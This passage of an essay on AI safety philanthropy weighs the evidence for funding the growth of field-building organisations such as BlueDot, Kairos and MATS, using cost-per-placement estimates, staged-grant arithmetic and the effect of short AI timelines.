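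BlueDot has better evidence about its 2022 course on AI alignment. Its staff later looked up the 342 people they had offered places. Eighteen were working on AI safety when they got the offer, and 123 were by 2024. Of the 105 newcomers, 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and the staff thought most of those 20 would not have entered the field without the course. The other 85 already hoped to enter it, and the staff thought the course had helped them do so sooner or do better work.

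The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. That is roughly £1,400 per newcomer, or £7,500 if you count only the 20. Even £7,500 is low compared with Arb Research's estimates for AI Safety Camp. However, the staff were judging their own course, and the field was growing quickly in those two years, so some of the 85 would probably have found jobs just as soon without it.

A donor deciding on BlueDot's next $25 million would want the same follow-up for a recent course, because the 2022 course was small and its students found it before BlueDot did any marketing. People who arrive through a large campaign could easily be less likely to change careers.

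### Fifty million dollars for Kairos

Kairos started in mid-2024. It supports AI safety groups at universities through its Pathfinder programme, and runs SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors. In January 2026 it had three staff. Later that year Kairos (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving had given it $50 million for two years. By then it had 12 staff and was aiming for 18 by the end of the year.

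Kairos's programmes had grown quickly even with its tiny team. Pathfinder went from 15 group organisers per semester to more than 100. SPAR was five times as large as when Kairos took it over, and its latest round received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier.

At $25 million a year, the grant is about a sixth of what the capacity-building team gave away in 2025. Salaries will use only a small part of it at first. If all 18 staff earned $270,000, the highest base salary in the job adverts, their pay would come to $4.9 million a year. Kairos gives no budget for the rest, but it plans more computing for SPAR, more workshops, a shared database of promising candidates, an incubator for new organisations, and a team with a large budget for short-lived opportunities.

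To estimate its impact, Kairos did what it calls a "shallow retrospective". An AI agent searched for former participants who now work full-time in AI safety, and staff checked each result by hand. They found about 80 people at organisations that met their fairly high standard. Kairos considers this number conservative. It attributes a large fraction of these careers mainly to its own work, partly because many of the people had not been in any other AI safety programme.

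Eighty is a respectable number for such a small team. But Kairos doesn't say how many participants it searched for or what the programmes cost, so readers can't calculate a placement rate or a cost per placement. Suppose a funder would pay $100,000 for each additional person in the field. Kairos would then need to add 500 people with its $50 million, more than six times as many as it found in its whole history, and none of them could be people who would have entered the field anyway.

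Thomas-Walters writes that Kairos raised the money "on" this retrospective, but the announcement doesn't say that, and Coefficient Giving has investigated other large grantees privately. Asya Bergal, the grantmaker who made the public case for capacity-building, had already written that there were "massive amounts of evidence" for the three kinds of programme Kairos runs. The public evidence is mostly the career survey and people's accounts of how they entered the field. It supports university groups, mentoring and workshops in general, but it can't show whether Kairos will use $25 million a year as well as it used its earlier, smaller budgets.

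### Why Berger wants less attention on the margin

In his March 2026 letter, Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the organisation had mostly worked in a "marginalist" mode until then. Staff tried to make the last dollar in each area do about as much good as the last dollar in every other, because if money did more good in one area, they should move more of it there. Nearly every fund was getting a larger budget in 2026, and Berger wanted staff to focus less on these trade-offs and more on ambitious goals.

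His main reason is that many of the best grants were "deeply inframarginal", meaning so far above the funding bar that its exact level hardly mattered. But staff first had to recruit a founder, or more or less create the organisation themselves, because these opportunities hadn't arrived as applications.

The scarce resource here is grantmakers' time. Suppose a grantmaker spends a month assessing $10 million of applications that turn out to be 10% better than the bar. The gain is equivalent to an extra $1 million spent at the bar. If they instead spend the month helping to start an organisation, and it succeeds, it will use $2 million five times as well as the bar requires, a gain equivalent to $8 million. Ignoring any money lost if the organisation fails, the second plan is better if its chance of success is above one in eight. This is still a marginal calculation, but it measures the value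 of the grantmaker's next month rather than the next dollar, so Berger's recommendation is less radical than it sounds.

He also says that Coefficient Giving's spending on AI might not rise much in 2026, because new organisations take far more staff time per dollar at the beginning. He would accept that if longer-term growth required it. He adds that the old trade-offs remain, because there is still much less money than there are good uses for it.

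Berger wants to keep what he sees as an important advantage of the marginal approach. A funder who supports anything above the bar doesn't need a grand strategy, so it stays open to grantees who know their area better than it does. Funders with a strategy can start treating grantees almost like subcontractors.

In its announcement, Kairos thanks Bergal and her team for "pushing us to be ambitious, and substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans. Bergal has seen many more programmes than most founders have, so this may well have been good advice. But a growth plan that a funder helped shape is weaker evidence that the people closest to the work independently favour growth.

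Berger uses MATS to show that early bets compound. Like Todd's Google example, this one relies on hindsight, and the letter doesn't list the outcomes of Open Philanthropy's other small grants from 2019. Berger discloses that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025.

### Whether funders held young organisations back

Kidd thinks funders should have paid for growth much sooner. In a 2025 article on why AI safety undervalues founders, he wrote that grantmakers had held back the growth of young organisations, sometimes deliberately. He blamed a widespread feeling that rapid growth is risky, and an influential 2022 memo that opposed building a mass movement because it would dilute the field. He pointed out that leading AI companies had meanwhile grown two- or threefold every year.

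Kidd disclosed a conflict of interest, since he leads a field-building organisation and would benefit if funders agreed with him. He also called the article a set of "hot takes" with less support than he would like, and accepted that holding an organisation back can sometimes be right.

Kidd didn't name an organisation that had asked for money to grow and been refused, so his charge is hard to check. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* records a £300,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to BlueDot in June 2023, and its *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* records another of about $2.5 million over two years from August 2024. Kidd could call the first grant throttling, while a cautious funder could say it started with a small grant and made a larger one after seeing enrolment rise. To decide between these interpretations, you would need to know how much BlueDot had asked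 for in 2023 and what it would have done with the extra money.

According to Kidd's figures from MATS, mentor applications were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, but the amount of research talent reaching the field was growing only 1.25-fold. He would like the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, but at 1.25-fold a year it would become six times larger. Tenfold growth would require 1.33-fold a year, which isn't a huge change, and hundredfold growth would require 1.78-fold.

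The gap between applications and working researchers is real, but it isn't evidence that cautious funders caused it. If organisations can't supervise additional junior staff, funding a larger fellowship will leave more people waiting for jobs.

### Whether fast growth lowers quality

Kidd says he doesn't really understand the worry about dilution. If a large introductory course brings in some weak candidates, later programmes and funders can turn them down. Even if the average quality of researchers falls, he expects total impact to rise.

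MATS's record gives him some support, since it shows no sign of a collapse as the programme grew to about 100 fellows per cohort. The share of alumni it reported working in AI safety stayed between 75% and 80%. However, the counts used different methods, and someone can have a job in AI safety and do mediocre research.

Growth makes selection harder. Kairos says many of the extra applications to SPAR seem to be of lower quality. The number of good applications has also risen, but more slowly. MATS now uses a language model to screen out applicants who clearly fall short and score the rest before mentors see them. This keeps the work manageable, but a programme that accepts one applicant in eighteen relies heavily on early ratings, which are unreliable.

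Some critics worried about a subtler kind of dilution, in which newcomers copy their mentors' views without examining them. In 2023 MATS replied that it made fellows write plans explaining which threat their research addressed and how it would help. It also mixed people from different research areas in its housing and discussion groups, and told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentors think without simply adopting their conclusions. These measures seem sensible, though MATS gave no evidence that they worked. Selection can't fix this problem, because the people most inclined to defer may have excellent technical skills.

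### More graduates than jobs

The objection about jobs is stronger. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. That is about as many as Erwan thinks work in the whole field.

If a field of 2,500 people grows by 25% in a year, it gains 625 jobs, enough for a little over a quarter of the graduates. The share who find jobs is probably higher, because some people leave their jobs, some graduates return to a degree, and some do two fellowships. But most fellowships can't match MATS's rate of 75–80% unless the field grows much faster. A funder who applies MATS's rate to a new programme is probably too optimistic.

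MATS has itself published some of the best evidence for this objection. In late 2025, it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Organisations that lack the capacity to train anyone hire only people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. The interviews were informal, but a fellowship programme has no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem that makes its graduates harder to place. Kidd has also said strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows.

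His answer to the jobs problem is that the field needs more founders. MATS replied similarly in 2023, pointing out that alumni had already started teams that were hiring. But if ten of every hundred fellows start five organisations between them, each organisation has to hire 18 people to employ the other ninety. A few might grow that large, and Apollo Research is a serious employer that a fellowship helped to produce, but the new organisations will also want senior staff.

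Field-builders can also train people for roles other than research. In April 2026 Kairos argued that generalists, who can run organisations, events and projects, had replaced researchers as the field's biggest gap. It had launched a residency for them with the research centre Constellation, and MATS added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn cohort. Kairos also plans an incubator for non-technical projects. In making these changes, field-builders accept much of the objection about junior researchers.

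But Kairos is also expanding SPAR, which trains mostly junior researchers, and expects to accept well over 500 people in the next round. It plans to hire research managers to support less experienced mentors, which might relieve the shortage a little. Otherwise, the case for growing SPAR depends on finding a few exceptional people among them.

### Trainees who make AI more powerful

Some people leave these programmes for capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful instead of safer. In the 2024 MATS survey, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) reported doing this. MATS first published a figure of 7%, then corrected it after finding that it had included two people outside the scope of the survey. Two more alumni in capabilities work replied too late to be counted, and including them would raise the figure to 4%. More than half the alumni didn't reply, and those working on capabilities may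 have been especially reluctant to tell MATS.

Someone from MATS later gave a less favourable figure in the discussion of Bergal's article. They reported that MATS's career records showed eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities, which means 11% of the two groups combined worked in capabilities.

Whether eight to one is good enough depends on how much harm an extra capabilities researcher does. In 2023 MATS thought one more safety researcher was worth five to ten more capabilities researchers, because so few people worked on safety and many capabilities researchers did nothing important. The person who gave the eight-to-one figure thought the number was now nearer 100, but didn't think ten was unreasonable. The programme comes out well ahead at any of these rates, but the rates are all guesses by people who run it. You would also have to leave out people who would have done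 the same work anyway. In 2023 the typical fellow was already a postgraduate in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, so MATS may have sent very few people into capabilities who wouldn't have gone there otherwise. By the same reasoning, it gets less credit for the safety researchers.

One commenter defended MATS with hypothetical numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sends 500 more people into each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. This will reassure people who care about the ratio, but not those who think safety research mainly needs more time, because AI companies would have 500 more people speeding up AI development.

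The largest harm might come from new companies. Another commenter argued that concern about catastrophic risk had helped to bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if you count them, capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the movement for these companies should also credit it with the wider effort to prevent catastrophes. She also thought new programmes could do little to speed up an industry that already attracts so much money and interest. Her second point is more useful to a funder, who can only affect future programmes. Habryka, who had assessed AI Safety Camp, thought it plausible but not obvious that capacity-building had done more harm than good.

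The possibility of harm weakens the comparison with startup investing. When a startup fails, the investor loses only the money, but a field-building organisation can be a huge success by its own measures and still do a lot of harm. If the funder is wrong about whether the work helps, growth makes the mistake larger.

Habryka suggested roughly judging programmes by where they send people. By this test, good programmes put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, while bad ones mostly send them to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power. Habryka didn't claim that this covers every case, but a funder could ask where a programme's recent alumni went before paying for it to grow.

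### If there are only a few years left

The growth test depends on an organisation having time to grow. Over ten years, the improving return of Riser, an invented charity, overtook that of its rival, Steady. But after three years, Riser has spent $475,000 and raised $700,000, a return of about 1.5 to 1. Steady would have raised $3.8 million with the same money.

Some forecasters now expect AI to change the situation within about that time. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasting group Sentinel has moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). If either is right, Kairos may still be spending its two-year grant when such AI arrives.

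Other researchers expect slower change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations adapt than on what AI can do. Even if AI takes over most research, people will still have to decide how to control and use it, so field-building wouldn't lose all its value at once.

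But a funder that takes the short forecasts seriously should care much less about what an organisation might become in 2035. It should ask what the organisation will achieve with this year's money, which is close to the marginal-impact test. It shouldn't accept a poor return now in the hope of a much better one in ten years, but it could still make a large grant to MATS or Kairos, because both already have working programmes and could expand them quickly.

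The time a newcomer needs before doing useful work then becomes crucial. Kairos originally estimated one to three years for its top participants, which led it to consider redirecting much of its work. It now estimates five to nine months. If human contributions stop mattering at the end of 2028, someone who joins in January 2027 and needs seven months to prepare can contribute for 17 months, while someone who needs two years can't contribute at all.

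The new estimate covers only the participants Kairos considers most promising, perhaps the top 10% in SPAR (about 50 people in a round of 500) and the top 30% in Pathfinder. Kairos hasn't published how many people it looked at or what it counts as impact. Staff may also be more likely to notice the people who change careers fastest and call them promising, which would make the estimated time too short.

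Bergal has also often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. She thinks short timelines count mainly against programmes for much younger people. Kairos believes people are moving faster because they feel more urgency. Some are dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs, so much of the harm will fall on them if the forecasts are wrong.

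The incubator will take longer to produce results, because it opens in early 2027 and its founders will then need time to hire people and do the work. Kairos's estimate of five to nine months is for individuals, so it can't justify this part of the plan.

Another commenter on Bergal's article guessed that about half the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers, but agreed that this argument applies much less to policy and communications. Several of the organisations MATS interviewed also expect to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. If these views are right, short timelines strengthen the case for Kairos's generalist programmes and weaken the case for a bigger SPAR.

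### Waiting for Anthropic's donors

One argument for growing now doesn't depend on having ten years. A commenter on Bergal's article expected far more money for AI safety very soon, partly from donors at Anthropic. Good people and projects would then be scarcer than money, and field-building produces both. It also takes time to set up, so starting only when the money arrives would be a mistake. In his letter, Berger also expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy.

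In late 2026, donations from people whose wealth is in Anthropic shares were still mostly an expectation. The company had not yet gone public in mid-November, when The Next Web published *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). These donors may have to wait before they can give much of their wealth away, and they may then prefer other causes.

The three organisations' published figures don't show the new money arriving either. Kairos's $50 million came from Coefficient Giving, MATS's donation page lists no cash gifts for 2026, and BlueDot's summary doesn't break down its $71 million by donor. At least two of the three are currently growing mainly on one funder's money. If Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures had halved their support for MATS in 2025, MATS would have had to raise another $10 million elsewhere, more than it raised from all its donors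 in 2024.

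## Using different tests at different stages

Todd's proposal would combine the two tests by leaving startups to expert "angel" donors, while people with less time relied on measured results. Funders also combine them by treating organisations differently as they get older and by giving money in stages.

### Donors with little time

Todd's division works well in global health, where GiveWell measures impact. A donor with only an evening for research will find his advice on meta-charities much harder to follow. Moore (2026) reports in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that Founders Pledge is the only impact-focused evaluator that covers them. The donor can read a charity's own evaluation, but Giving What We Can's is more than a hundred pages long, and few other meta-charities publish a comparable one.

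Giving through a fund is easier. EA Funds, which is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, argues that individual donors mostly hear about organisations with communications staff and established networks, which tend to need extra money least. It accepts that some well-connected donors may find better opportunities than a fund would. EA Funds made this argument while asking for donations, but it is probably right that donors tend to miss less visible organisations, as few outsiders would have heard of MATS when it had five fellows.

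The donor then has to choose a fund. Giving What We Can assesses funds to help donors choose, and since 2023 its own pooled fund for catastrophic risks has relied on two of them, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that both are closing. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, has a different team, and Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated it, according to the [*Effective Altruism Funds*] page on Giving What We Can's site.

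The closest thing to Todd's angels is Meta Charity Funders, a circle of about ten donors who each expect to give roughly $100,000 a year or more. Unlike Todd's angels, who had plenty of time, its members do this alongside their normal jobs. Meta Charity Funders tells applicants that its members spend about 100 hours in total on the initial review, or about 100 minutes per application if there are 60. In the first round, in 2023, the organisers cut 101 applications to 38, and the group interviewed 20 applicants and funded six projects. Meta Charity Funders reported that by then many members had nearly reached their donation limits for the year or had less time than expected.

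### Half the budget

Coefficient Giving treats new and established fundraising organisations differently. Kestrel, the commenter who invented the Antarctic charity, said the funder often pays for everything for a few years and then about half. The funder's own rule, in its *RFP on Effective Giving* (2026), is looser. It aims to provide "at most 50% of operational funding for more established organizations" and is comfortable with a larger share for newer ones, but it doesn't promise to cover a whole budget for any length of time. Most grants from this call will last one or two years and will not be renewable by default.

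The staff consider both kinds of evidence for organisations of any age. Their criteria include an organisation's track record, with an estimate of its return, and its potential to grow, but they don't say how much weight each one gets. Age therefore has a clearer effect on how much of an organisation's budget they will fund than on which test they apply.

Suppose a new group has a budget of $500,000 and Coefficient Giving pays 90% of it. The group needs $50,000 from other donors. If the funder later decides the group is established and pays only half, the group needs $250,000 from others to keep the same budget. If its budget has doubled by then, it needs $500,000, ten times as much as before. The fastest-growing groups therefore face the largest gaps, and a cautious director might decide to grow more slowly.

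The cap also gives the director a reason to look for other donors early. That makes the group safer and gives people outside Coefficient Giving a chance to notice if its staff have misjudged the group. The funder's AI safety team evidently doesn't apply a 50% limit to everyone, since Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplied 96% of MATS's donations in 2025.

A cap is useful only if other donors can cover the rest. Moore puts Coefficient Giving's usual budget for fundraising organisations at about $7 million a year. The programme's total budget, which includes careers organisations, has roughly tripled in 2026. If fundraising organisations get the same share of that budget as before and Coefficient Giving pays half their costs, other donors would have to roughly triple their giving too. Moore calls Meta Charity Funders a key source of money for small and new groups, but its members gave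 only about $530,000 in their spring 2025 round.

The cap also leads some donors to mistake a funding gap for a sign that extra money would do little. Kestrel asked for published summaries that would correct this mistake for particular organisations. Coefficient Giving keeps its assessments private, but Basnak offered to discuss grantees with interested donors. That helps someone considering a $100,000 gift, but someone with $500 to give and one free evening is unlikely to arrange a call.

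A matching offer shows more clearly that a funder wants others to give too. Meta Charity Funders offered to match up to $200,000 in donations to Giving What We Can because it hoped to make a fairly large grant without providing too much of the organisation's 2024 budget.

### Three grants instead of one

Development Innovation Ventures offered separate grants for pilots, tests and expansion. Coefficient Giving is now trying something similar in global health, with new funds that will each tackle one problem. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers a new fund $200,000 to $10 million for up to two years to develop its plans, and $10 million to $50 million or more for ideas that are ready to grow. The first grant does not guarantee a second, and the staff expect some funds to close when their managers discover problems.

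An invented example shows why this can be worth doing. A hundred groups each propose a new way of recruiting donors. A pilot costs $50,000, a proper test $250,000, and a national expansion $2 million. If the method works, the expansion raises $20 million for effective charities; otherwise it raises nothing. One group in five passes the pilot, and half of those pass the test. The funder could get a return of 3 to 1 elsewhere.

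| Stage | Groups funded | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 100 | $5 million |
| Test | 20 | $5 million |
| Expansion | 10 | $20 million |
| All stages | | $30 million |

The ten successful groups raise $200 million, a return of 6.7. If the funder had promised every group all three grants at the start, it would have spent $230 million to raise the same $200 million, a return of less than 1.

The pilots are valuable because they help the funder decide which groups should get the larger grants. They raise no money themselves, so a donor who looked only at their multipliers would reject them all. A group that passes its pilot has an even chance of raising $20 million. Its expected cost from then on is $1.25 million, because the funder pays for the expansion only if the test succeeds. Funding the group from that point is therefore expected to raise $6.25 million more than spending the same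 money elsewhere. The $50,000 for the pilot would have raised $150,000 elsewhere, so the pilot is worth funding if its chance of success is above 2.4%.

All this depends on the funder ending support for groups that fail a review. Suppose the staff like the founders and let half the groups that fail each review continue. The funder then pays for 60 tests and 35 expansions, the total cost rises to $90 million, and the return falls to 2.2, less than the money could return elsewhere.

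Stopping is easier if everyone agrees in advance what would count as failure. Meta Charity Funders' advice includes a model application from an imaginary group that raises money at Hogwarts. Its founder says the group should close if it meets less than 80% of its targets, and sets a target for counterfactual return of 1 to 1 in the first year and 3 to 1 in the second. This is a sensible way to combine the tests, because the funder accepts a poor return at first, as Riser's donor had to, but checks a year later that it is improving.

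### What a year's wait costs

The example assumes that successful groups lose nothing by waiting for their test results, but they might have grown during that time. Suppose a group raises $1 million a year and would double that every year if it got its large grant now. It would raise $62 million over the next five years. If it instead stays at $1 million for a year while the funder waits for more evidence, and then starts doubling, it will raise $31 million over those five years. The difference is the $32 million it would have raised in the fifth year, minus the $1 million it raises during the year of waiting.

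The loss is smaller for slower-growing organisations. A group growing by 25% a year, roughly Giving What We Can's rate since 2015, would lose a fifth of its five-year total. If there were no deadline, the same growth would happen a year later.

A funder could avoid the wait by expanding all 20 groups that pass the pilot, without a test. The table applies these losses to the earlier example:

| | Total cost | Raised, if groups grow 25% a year | Raised, if groups double every year |
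|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, a year's test, then expansion | $30 million | $160 million | $100 million |
| Pilot, then immediate expansion | $45 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Skipping the test costs another $15 million, which would have raised $45 million elsewhere. Skipping is therefore worthwhile only if waiting would cost more than $45 million, which happens when the successful groups grow by more than about 29% a year. This gives some support to Kidd's complaint that cautious grants hold young organisations back. But the growth has to last for the whole five years, and the research on companies suggests that a funder who expects repeated doubling will usually be wrong.

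The funder may also be able to decide faster. Meta Charity Funders closed its autumn 2025 round at the end of October and planned to pay grants in mid-December. Coefficient Giving plans to take about two and a half months over the first grants for its global health funds and up to seven months over the larger ones. Alternatively, the funder could give a group enough money to keep growing during the test, which would cost more but wouldn't commit the funder to the full expansion.

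When a short grant runs out, an organisation may have to wait for funding again. A reader of Coefficient Giving's *Request for proposals effective careers* (2026) asked why its grants would normally be non-renewable. The funder replied that the grants were experimental and that committing to renewals would leave less money for new opportunities, but that it would probably consider continuing support for groups that did well. This lets the funder stop supporting a group, but a director whose grant ends in six months may not want to hire anyone.

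### Who makes the first grants

Meta Charity Funders' *Request for Proposals* (2025) sets different standards for organisations at different ages. Grants under $50,000 are for groups with a strong team and a great idea but no track record, while larger grants are for groups with a very promising record and a demonstrated funding gap. The funder prefers organisations less than five years old with budgets well under $1 million. It is wary of projects that want to more than double their budget after less than a year of success, though a donor using the growth test might find such a request exciting.

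In the spring 2025 round, most of the money went to groups that had figures for their results. Giv Effektivt, a Danish fundraiser that estimated its multiplier at between 9.5 and 21.7, got $210,000. Mieux Donner, which had been raising money in France for less than a year, got $149,333. Its multiplier was 1.2 on donations so far and 9.4 with pledges included, so the case for that grant relied mostly on a forecast. Meta Charity Funders reported that the five grants under $50,000 totalled $120,000. One of them gave $18,000 to a Latin American programme to help people start charities. The members thought the programme might not succeed as planned but was worth trying as a cheap experiment.

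Even applicants for the small grants need a focused plan, quick ways to find out whether it is working, and a route to other funders. The circle has rejected projects because they seemed unlikely to find enough money later, although it exists to support projects that other major funders probably won't. One commenter asked how a project could meet both conditions, and suggested that larger funders might reject it now but support it once it had a longer record. In that case, different funders would support different stages, and a good project could still fail if nobody took over in time.

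AI safety projects can apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which launched in August 2026 with about $1 million. Grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000, and individuals can apply at any time, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The staff want ideas they wouldn't have thought to ask for, and expect most grants to achieve little or nothing. They argue that the field has many programmes for training people but too few for starting organisations that could employ them, so whether a pilot happens may depend on a first $25,000.

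The fund has asked donors to judge it by its quarterly reports, the first of which is due by the end of 2026. These should show how quickly it answers applicants and what it supports, but they can't show much about its judgement for a while. If one grant in a hundred leads to a huge success, a fund that spends its first $1 million on 40 grants of $25,000 has only a one-in-three chance of having made one.

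The Long-Term Future Fund's former managers are keeping control of about $2.8 million, most of its remaining money. They plan to spend much of it through Lightcone Commons, a platform started by Oliver Habryka that is expected to distribute around $20 million in its first round. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. This is Todd's division of labour, with the evaluators also receiving a fee of 2% of the money they recommend.

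### Whether grantmakers can judge growth

In 2025, after several funders had turned down an AI policy group, its head looked up the staff of five AI safety funders. None of the grantmakers seemed to have made grants at a traditional foundation. The group's head had spent five years running funding rounds for homelessness services, where applicants could see the scoring system in advance. For instance, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as promised. The AI safety funders had sent the policy group short rejections without scores.

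The critic had an obvious reason to be annoyed, but written criteria would help applicants and make it harder for staff to favour people they like. Experience at a traditional foundation would less clearly help a funder spot the next MATS. Counting flats works for judging a housing programme because the programme does much the same thing every year. A funder judging a new organisation has to predict what its founders will do with ten times the money, and experience of building organisations may help more with that than foundation experience.

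The Long-Term Future Fund tried to get this experience by using part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the fund's former lead argues that full-time grantmakers have too little contact with such work to gain the deep knowledge needed to back overlooked ideas. EA Funds has still given its new AI fund a full-time team, partly because it thinks a full-time leader transformed its Animal Welfare Fund. Lowe Lundin, who runs the new fund, previously led Meta Charity Funders and worked on AI in venture capital, so at least some of that experience is relevant to judging startups.

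People who know a small field well also tend to know the applicants. A commenter on the closure said that many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing the grants. The commenter thought this was inevitable and acceptable if everyone recognised it. A donor can't easily avoid this problem, because the people who know a team best, such as someone who has worked with its founder for two years, are also the least independent judges of it.

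Records of past predictions would be more useful than grantmakers' CVs. Coefficient Giving has published one comparison of predicted returns with later estimates. In *Reflecting on Our Recent Effective Giving RFP*, Basnak (2025) expected the 11 grants from its first open call to return about 4.3 to 1. A year later, staff estimated the return for ten grantees at about 5 to 1. That is encouraging, but the same funder made both estimates, and predicting how a fundraiser will do next year is much easier than predicting which group will be huge in ten years.

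The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants after 2017, and its managers scored applications from −5 to +5. Comparing those scores with what the projects later achieved could show donors which managers had been good at recognising promising projects. Donors could use this straight away on Lightcone Commons, where they have to choose whose judgement to follow. It would be much less useful for judging the Transformative AI Fund, because its decision-makers are new.
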